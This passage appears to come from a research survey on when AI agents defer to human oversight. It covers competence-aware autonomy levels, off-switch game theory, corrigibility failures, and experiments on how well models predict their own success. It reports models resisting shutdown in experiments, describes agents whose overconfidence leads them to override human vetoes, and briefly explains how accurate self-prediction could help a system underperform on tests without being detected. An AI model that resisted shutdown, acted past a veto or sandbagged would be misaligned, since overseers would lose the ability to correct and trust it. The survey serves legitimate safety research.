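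- The human feedback model lists the signals a person can give, how likely each signal is, what helping costs the person, and what the person would probably do after taking over.

They use four levels of autonomy. At level 0 (no autonomy), a person carries out the action. At level 1 (verified autonomy), the system needs approval before it acts. At level 2 (supervised autonomy), it acts while a person watches and can override it. At level 3 (unsupervised autonomy), it acts with nobody involved.

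The planner chooses an action and a level together, but only from the levels the profile permits. Designers can use the profile to set permanent limits, such as a legal ban on driving autonomously near a school, and cautious starting limits that may later be relaxed. Basich and colleagues advise stricter starting limits where failure would be more serious.

The system learns to predict a person's responses by recording each approval, disapproval, override or absence of an override, along with the situation, the action and the level of autonomy. If the person nearly always approves of a robot opening blue doors in one building, the system learns that asking about them wastes time. If the person keeps overriding the robot at a certain crossing, the system learns that working there under supervision requires frequent intervention, and the robot may hand over control or take another route.

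Basich and colleagues define a system's "competence" for an action as the level of autonomy that would be most efficient if the system could predict the person's responses perfectly, not as its chance of success. Competence depends on both the person and the machine, so a capable robot with a distrustful supervisor has low competence. This lets the system account for dangers it cannot detect, such as black ice, but it also inherits the supervisor's mistakes. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) instead derives indicators of competence from a machine's assessment of its own knowledge and abilities.

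### Gated exploration and the convergence result

A system that only used its starting levels of autonomy would never find out whether it could do without help, but trying new levels at random would be dangerous. Under gated exploration, the system may consider a level next to one it already has, favoring levels it expects to take little effort, but a person must give permission before it uses a level outside the profile. For example, a car that drivers rarely override in clear weather and light traffic could request permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions only.

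In *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues proved that if the starting profile contains only autonomy levels the person would allow, gated exploration never adds one the person would not allow. The proof is short because they define a safe level as one the person would allow, so it gives no protection against a person who allows too much autonomy.

The 2020 paper's main theorem states that the system eventually uses the least costly level everywhere. It assumes that:

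- the person responds consistently, apart from a little noise, and according to fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation, action and level;
- the system keeps encountering every combination of situation and action, so that its predictions settle on those probabilities;
- a path of levels that the person would permit leads from the starting profile to the best level.

The result holds in the limit of unlimited feedback and does not predict how many mistakes the system will make along the way.

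### The delivery robot and the car

Basich and colleagues tested the system in simulation, averaging results over ten trials. A delivery robot had to cross streets and open doors on a campus. It could start only at level 0 or 1 at these obstacles, but could work unsupervised elsewhere. When the robot repeated a single delivery, the share of its actions at each level changed as follows.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
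|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot was using the best level in almost all the situations its route could lead to. Across the whole campus, it still used the best level in only about 90% of situations, because it had stopped visiting places off its route. With random deliveries, it came close to 100% across the campus, but this took about 450 episodes and 375 signals.

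In the driving test, a car had to pass an obstruction by entering the oncoming lane. It needed approval to start the manoeuvre. Once in the lane, where waiting for an answer would be unsafe, it either drove under supervision or handed over control. It reached the best level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 signals, and eventually passed the obstruction entirely unsupervised.

These numbers are encouraging evidence that the system reduces people's workload, which is its objective, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Even if all 60 signals had concerned one situation and none had been an override, the override rate in that situation could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

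### When feedback is rare, wrong or late

When feedback is rare, the system learns little about unusual situations, which are often the dangerous ones. Feedback also becomes rarer as the system succeeds. Once the car drove unsupervised, it received no more feedback, so it could not have learned that conditions had changed. An owner could fix this by putting a random sample of unsupervised actions back under supervision, though this would take some human time.

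Random mistakes by the person mostly slow learning down. In the 2022 simulations, the system reached the best level in all reachable situations even when the simulated person gave the right signal only 80% of the time, though it needed about twice as many signals as with more consistent people. It also coped with a person who gave the right signal 60% of the time at first and improved by ten percentage points per episode.

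Feedback can also look random to a robot that lacks the features its supervisor uses, such as whether a door must be pushed or pulled when the robot can only open push doors. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the delivery robot at first lacked several features that the simulated supervisor used, including visibility at crossings. On a repeated delivery, the standard system never reached the best level of autonomy in as many as 40% of the situations it had visited. A version that searched for missing features scored over 40 percentage points higher. With random deliveries, this version reached nearly 100%, but it could only add features that its sensors already recorded.

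Real people give less consistent feedback than simulated ones. Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car. Several features of the situation made a given type of override more likely with one driver and less likely with the other, and no correlation was stronger than about 0.55. They also suggest that a driver with traffic waiting behind may override a car that is sensibly holding back. A system that learned from such overrides would learn to act as impatiently as the driver.

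Systematic errors like this do not average out, and the system's costs can make them worse. In one 2022 simulation, taking over cost the driver 10, supervising cost 1, and an override cost a further 10. If the chance of an override is q, supervised driving costs 1 + 10q, which is less than the cost of handing over control when q is below 0.9. That threshold is reasonable only if the driver catches every dangerous action. If the driver missed one in a hundred and each miss caused a crash costing 10,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.08.

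The model treats a person's response as immediate, so late feedback is harder to incorporate. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that responses may be delayed, but leave the transfer of control to other research. Suppose the coding agent installs a patch while an engineer watches, and the next day the engineer finds that the patch charges customers twice. The system has already recorded the lack of an override as a sign that the action was acceptable. It would need a way to trace the complaint back to the patch and correct the record.

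### Language-model agents with open-ended tasks

The full model does not carry over easily. It needs a finite list of situations and actions and, in the 2022 paper, a fully specified model of how the world responds. Nobody can write such a list for "fix the double charge". An agent that writes its own programs can invent actions that are not on the list. It may also never meet the same situation twice, in which case it would not meet the convergence assumption that situations recur.

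Grouping actions into broad types keeps the number of types manageable but can put very different actions together. "Edit a file" covers both correcting a typo and changing how a shop charges cards. Finer groups need more feedback. With 20 types of action in 10 settings, there are 200 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that a person would reject fewer than 5% of the actions in each combination would take 59 approvals in a row per combination, or 11,800 in total.

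A language-model agent also writes the request that the person reads, so the person may approve a risky command because the explanation is persuasive. The convergence theorem assumes that approval depends only on the situation, the action and the level. If persuasion also affects approval, the agent's record of approvals partly measures how persuasive its explanations are.

The autonomy profile and gated exploration are easier to transfer because neither needs a complete model of the world. A harness can store the permitted level for each type of action, block anything above it, and let the agent request a higher level by submitting its record of approvals and overrides. For the web shop, the engineer might let the agent run scripts unsupervised on the test machine, require approval for patches to the live site, and keep the deletion of payment records at level 0 no matter how good the agent's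 record becomes.

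## Formal models of when an agent defers to people

A competence-aware system cannot go beyond the levels in its autonomy profile. That protection fails if the agent finds a way around the profile. Researchers have therefore also studied when an agent that could stop people from overruling it would have a reason to let them overrule it. In their models, this depends heavily on how sure the agent is that it has the right goal.

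### Why an agent might resist shutdown

An instrumental subgoal is a goal that an agent adopts because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share several such subgoals unless their designers counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a chess robot. The robot has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it could then no longer play chess. It also has a reason to acquire computing resources, which would help it play.

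Omohundro put self-knowledge on the same list. A system that rewrites its own software might permanently improve its play or accidentally change its goal, so it has a reason to model itself carefully first. If he is right, capable agents will tend to seek accurate self-models even if no one builds these models for them.

Several philosophers have replied that this proves less than it seems to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent can also seek some power without seeking all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare this to states, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor.

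Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random. He finds no better than even odds that the agent would choose to promote its own survival or gather resources, but he does find a bias towards preserving its desires and keeping choices open. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents would pursue power by default, but shows that it often predicts little unless one knows the agent's final goals or the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

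Results about random goals matter less for an agent that is halfway through a known task. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) points out that an early shutdown makes any goal that takes time harder to achieve. The coding agent therefore has some incentive to keep running until it has fixed the double charge. Whether it acts on that incentive depends on its other goals, such as doing what the engineer asks.

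Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore looks like confusion over conflicting instructions, although these are old models and nothing serious was at stake in the test.

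### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to get the person as much value as possible. It moves first and can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

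| Robot's choice | Value if the person would allow the action | Value if the person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative. Theorem 1 covers a rational person, who allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. In that case

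Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first term is the expected gain from cases where the action is good, and the second is the expected loss from cases where it is bad. Neither can be negative, so the robot never does worse by deferring. If it thinks the action could be good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

In the proof, waiting improves on acting only when U is negative, by avoiding the loss, and improves on switching off only when U is positive, by adding the gain. The robot compares waiting with the better of these alternatives, so its incentive to wait is the smaller of the two improvements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this incentive to the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no such reason to leave it alone.

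### A worked example

Suppose a patch is worth +10 to the web shop with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Installing it without asking is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Proposing it to a rational engineer is worth 9 on average, because the engineer rejects the patch if it is harmful. The incentive to defer is min{9, 5} = 5.

Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that the patch is good with probability 0.999. It then values acting at 9.99 − 0.05 = 9.94 and deferring at 9.99, so its incentive to defer falls to 0.05. If waiting for the engineer lowers the payoff by 0.1, the agent will act alone. It expects 9.94 but gets 4 on average, while asking would have given it an average of 8.9. In general, a delay that lowers the payoff by c removes the incentive to defer once the agent puts the chance of harm below c/L, where L is the size of the loss. In this example, the threshold is 0.1/50,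 or 0.2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concluded that an agent that is overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct. Making the agent as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use to people, because it would have no idea what they want. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

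### When the person makes mistakes

Theorem 1 applies only when the person never errs. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They prove that a robot certain of U will defer only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates what the person wants from their signals. When the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

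To model people who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the engineer would approve the good patch 73% of the time and the bad one only 0.7% of the time. Deferring would be worth about 6.5, compared with 4 for acting without asking. An agent that believed the patch was good with probability 0.999 would value deferring at about 7.3 and acting at 9.94, so it would act without asking.

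When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × P(C).

R is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if people overruled it at random. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain enough, and the person's choices track value closely enough, to outweigh that loss.

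*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed the assumptions about the shapes of these curves and showed that the decision depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. (The printed theorem has a mistake in the loss term, which should contain the person's chance of error, as it does in the proof.) If the engineer errs equally often on good and bad patches, the example works out as follows.

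| Agent's belief that the patch is good | Incentive to defer to a perfect engineer | Error rate at which the incentive disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

An agent with the correct belief would defer even to an engineer who is wrong a third of the time, but with a belief of 0.999 it would overrule one who is wrong once in a hundred. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example with a similarly low limit. An assistant that is 90% sure its client will like a hotel, and thinks the downside is small, does better to book without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%.

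Neth accepts that an agent can reasonably ignore mistaken vetoes if it started with sensible beliefs about what people want. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and correct starting beliefs about those preferences are presumably just as hard to specify.

Neth also describes how accurate self-knowledge could weaken deference. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent that knew its own limits would not be certain of this. In some situations, that doubt can make it rational for the agent to refuse free information, including information about what people want.

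### When the agent knows things the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant writes code to delete files for a user whose operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0. The code is also equally likely to suit either version. The user knows which version is installed, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The table shows what running the code is worth, and not running it is worth 0.

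| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the user can tell from being asked that the code is for the new version, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

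In this example, the assistant has the right goal and the user is rational, yet under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without asking. If the assistant could tell the user which version its code suits, the user could make every decision and their average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the agent defer less often, although it never lowers the best achievable payoff. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

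### When the agent's model is wrong

The most serious objection concerns errors that the agent's uncertainty does not account for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs examples of such errors in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot learns what a person values from the person's behaviour.

In Carey's first game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which and can advise the robot. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot read the −50 as +54. The faulty robot is still unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but either is better than 1, so no advice can stop it from taking the risky action. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time and contribute −2.5 to the average. The other 95%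 of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the person's average payoff is negative whatever advice they give.

Adding a shutdown command helps if the robot is hard-coded to obey it, but not if the robot decides whether to obey. With hard-coded obedience, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown, which earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can avoid the situation where the command takes effect.

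Carey tried two ways to remove the robot's incentive to avoid shutdown. A large reward for shutting down made even a robot that was working properly shut down, so it produced nothing. Giving the robot whatever reward it would have received by continuing worked when avoiding shutdown had a small downside, but failed when avoiding it brought even a trivial benefit.

Theorem 1 does not apply to these games because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey's robot has the right probabilities for the two cases it considers, but assigns no probability to the sign error. Designers could add the sign error to its model, but other errors would always remain, and reasoning about every possible error is intractable. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify. It should work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong, and the system should have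 no incentive to remove it. His examples disprove the guarantee, but their numbers are invented, so they don't show how often such failures would happen.

In his paper on shutdown, Thorstad argues that catastrophic failures of this kind arise only under strong assumptions. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares what people want has a further reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which will eat something disgusting if nobody objects but drops it when told to. Evidence from such a request has no effect on Carey's robot. The disagreement is therefore about how likely a capable agent is to be that badly wrong about what people value, and that likelihood can't be derived from either side's mathematics.

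Some remedies also make an agent less useful. Thorstad examines a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one example, pressing a button gives the agent three more steps, enough to collect an extra coin. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring.

### Competence and the right goal

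The off-switch game uses a single probability that an action is good, which combines the chance that the agent can do what it is trying to do with the chance that people want it done. An agent can be accurate about what it can do and still be wrong about what people want.

Suppose the coding agent knows that 99% of its patches work as it intends, but one patch in ten is intended to do the wrong thing, such as blocking customers who deliberately buy the same item twice. If the two problems are independent, a patch is good with probability 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. With the same values of +10 and −50, the true incentive to ask is about 5.45, but an agent that considers only its competence calculates 0.5. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the agent installs the patch without asking and forgoes about 4.45 on average, even though its estimate of its competence is correct.

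Estimating the two probabilities requires different evidence. A test suite can show that a patch does what the agent intended, but someone has to judge whether the intention was right. Thorstad's paper on power-seeking describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but that learned to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Such an agent could predict exactly how many keys it would collect and still be useless for opening chests. Thorstad expects mistakes this crude to become rarer as systems train on broader data, but greater capability does not guarantee the right goal. An agent may also lose its original goal through goal drift.

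### Whether better self-knowledge makes an agent safer

These models suggest that accurate self-knowledge makes a well-aimed agent safer and a badly aimed one more effective.

The first half holds mainly for overconfident agents. In the worked example, an agent that believed 0.999 when the truth was 0.9 lost 4.9 per decision by not asking. An agent that believed 0.9 when the truth was 0.999 would ask unnecessarily and lose only 0.05. Experiments have often found language models overconfident about their own success, so correcting them should usually help. But correcting an underconfident agent makes it ask less often, which removes a check that might have caught a wrong goal.

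An agent that has no doubts about its goal can still have a reason to support oversight if it knows it is fallible. Clark calls an agent "settled" if it regards both its goal and its competence in pursuing it as beyond correction. For such an agent, the possibility that people will intervene has only downsides. An agent that expects to make mistakes has a reason to keep people able to intervene, as long as their corrections serve its goal. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more competent, even if it judges its competence perfectly.

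The second half follows from the decision theory of self-estimates, which measures gains by the agent's own goal. Recalibration raised agent B's total in the scoring example, and that calculation holds whether or not people share the agent's goal. If the agent's goal conflicts with theirs, better self-knowledge helps it choose what it can achieve at their expense. Clark likewise argues that two agents with the same goal can pose very different risks if one is better at modelling its environment, including the people who control it.

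This half has exceptions too. A badly aimed agent with an accurate self-model would also recognise attempts that were likely to fail and make fewer of them. That reduces harm if most of the damage comes from botched attempts, but increases it if most comes from successes, and people would see fewer failures that could alert them to the problem. The size of the error in the goal also matters. Thorstad's example of a slight misalignment is a system that values people drinking green tea a little too much, and making that system more effective would do little harm.

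The evidence for both parts of this argument is mostly theoretical. According to Clark, the claim that agents treat their own competence as settled is untested, and the off-switch results come from proofs and simulations. Until people can check an agent's goal, even an excellent self-model does not weaken the case for a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

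## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own success

In most of the formal models so far, an agent's decisions depend on an estimate of how well it will do. Experiments on such estimates in language models go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which tested whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly and called the estimate P(IK), for "the probability that I know". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extended the idea to agents as P(IS), "the probability that I succeed". An agent's success depends on a long series of file edits, commands and tests, so more can go wrong after the prediction than when a model answers a question.

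### Predictions made before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues tested models on the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, a model estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, after a warning that failure would be a very serious mistake. Separately, it tried to solve the task. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise use it to solve the task and then report the result as a prediction.

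Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most were better than chance at predicting which ones. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so better programming ability doesn't reliably make a model better at predicting which of its programs will work.

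Newer models are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a strong model with downloadable weights, and two small models on tasks done by typing commands in a terminal. Each model predicted its success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the figures were 15, 24 and 41. The models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but their actual success rates fell by more.

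Each model attempted each task 32 times, which measures its true chance of success much better than a single attempt. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. On another, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, so it sometimes correctly predicts that it is unlikely to succeed.

GLM-5.2, the best of the three models, had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark. It succeeded in 73% of attempts there, so predicting a 73% chance of success on every task would have scored 0.20 or better.

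### Work contracts with a penalty for failure

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. They used only tasks that every model had passed or every model had failed, and covered all 512 possible sequences of passed and failed tasks, so half the contracts overall were solvable. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received a slightly different set.) A model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would average $0.50 per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its program had worked and how much it had earned so far.

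GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve and its stated chances of success fell only a little. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with only slight gains in AUROC.

A model can earn more without getting better at telling which contracts it can solve, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it can solve 50 of 100 contracts and rates them as follows.

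| Stated chance of success | Contracts it can solve | Contracts it can't solve | Profit from accepting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 15 | $20 |
| 70% | 15 | 35 | −$20 |

The agent earns nothing if it accepts every contract, but $20 if it accepts only those it rates at 90%. Its estimates are the same in both cases, and so is its AUROC of 0.70. It can tell better contracts from worse ones, but its inflated estimates put every contract above the break-even threshold of 50%.

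Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices made sense given their stated estimates. They grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far and looked in each group for a threshold of estimated success that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. The thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. At even stakes, a threshold above 50% implies that a model gives losses more weight than gains, and by this measure every model was risk-averse.

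The models' choices were therefore roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Teaching the models to weigh risks better would not correct the estimates.

The apparent aversion to risk may instead arise because a model, after failing, discounts its estimates when deciding whether to accept a contract, without lowering the figures it states. In the example, a risk-neutral model that discounts its stated 70% to the actual 30% should decline those contracts. The prompt also instructed the models to decline any contract they were not confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

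Barkan and colleagues note that overconfidence would also hinder an AI system that tried to hide its abilities by aiming for a specific low score on a test. Suppose it aims for 50% and predicts that it can answer every question correctly. It tries to answer half of them correctly and answers the rest wrongly on purpose. If it gets only 70% of the first half right, it scores 35%, and the low score might reveal that it is hiding its abilities. A system that predicted its own success more accurately could land closer to its target and avoid leaving this clue.

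### Estimates before and after longer work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work, the second agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch. In another condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows 95% intervals in brackets where the researchers reported them.

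| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
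| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The overconfidence is too large to be a sampling accident. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%.

The estimates of discrimination are much less certain because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. Only one of the intervals in the table lies entirely above 0.5. All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before attempting them than afterward, but no difference was statistically significant on its own.

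If the pattern is real, a plausible patch may reassure a reviewer more than it should. In one task, which involved a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success, reasoning that the setting's correct internal name would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

As with GLM-5.2, each model's average success rate would have been a better guide than any of the methods tested. The lowest Brier scores that any method achieved were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5. Predicting that rate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively. An owner needs past results to know the rate, but a few dozen graded tasks would give a rough figure.

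### Confidence during the work

An agent that could tell midway that it was failing could stop before using up its budget. Kaddour and colleagues had the second agent read the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Between the first and last readings, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5.

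The agents' estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline may not reflect growing realism. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). At the last checkpoint, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5. An owner who stopped Claude Opus 4.5 whenever its estimate dropped below a set threshold would have stopped successful runs about as often as failing ones.

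In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the agent had up to 70 tool calls to fix each of 499 faults from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It estimated its own chance of success after every call and again after submitting its answer. The researchers told it in the prompt that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they eventually solved, but it kept rising slowly on the tasks they failed. Four of the ten models and settings discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models.

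Confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts. They also differed in who judged the work: one had the worker judge itself, while the other used an observer whose prompt mentioned signs of confusion. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Before treating a drop in an agent's confidence as a warning, its owner would have to check whether drops had preceded failures in its earlier runs.

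### Lowering every estimate or picking out the failures

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The reviewer could have lowered every estimate by the same amount, which would make the average more realistic but leave the ranking of patches unchanged. If it instead lowered its estimates more for patches that fail, the ranking would improve too.

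Looking for bugs led GPT-5.2-Codex to lower every estimate, by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, and did not improve its AUROC. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by recalibrating the estimates from its ordinary reviews with Platt scaling. The ordinary reviews also cost less, averaging $0.23 each compared with $0.52 when the model looked for bugs.

The other two models seem to have identified some of the failures. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its estimates by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failed ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 and 16 points, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Neither increase in AUROC was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so a larger experiment might not reproduce them.

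In one case, looking for bugs led to a real improvement in prediction. A failed patch for a library catalogue had added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

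Looking for bugs also made the three models agree less often. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When the reviewers looked for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. An owner who trusted a prediction because all three models agreed would usually have been misled.

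### Search tools and code tools

The tool an agent uses to check its answers may also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings: without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning in using the tool. For general knowledge questions, the tool was a search engine, and for mathematics problems, it was a program that runs Python code. The table shows the model's average confidence in its answers to the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

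| Question set | Tool | Without the tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Search still raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools affect confidence differently because they give different feedback. Faulty code often crashes, which is a clear sign of a mistake, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer.

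This fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate the tool's effect, because the search questions were about general knowledge and the code questions were about mathematics. The model is also very small by current standards. Code made it only somewhat less confident, and its average confidence in wrong answers was still at least 86.8%.

### Newer models judging finished work

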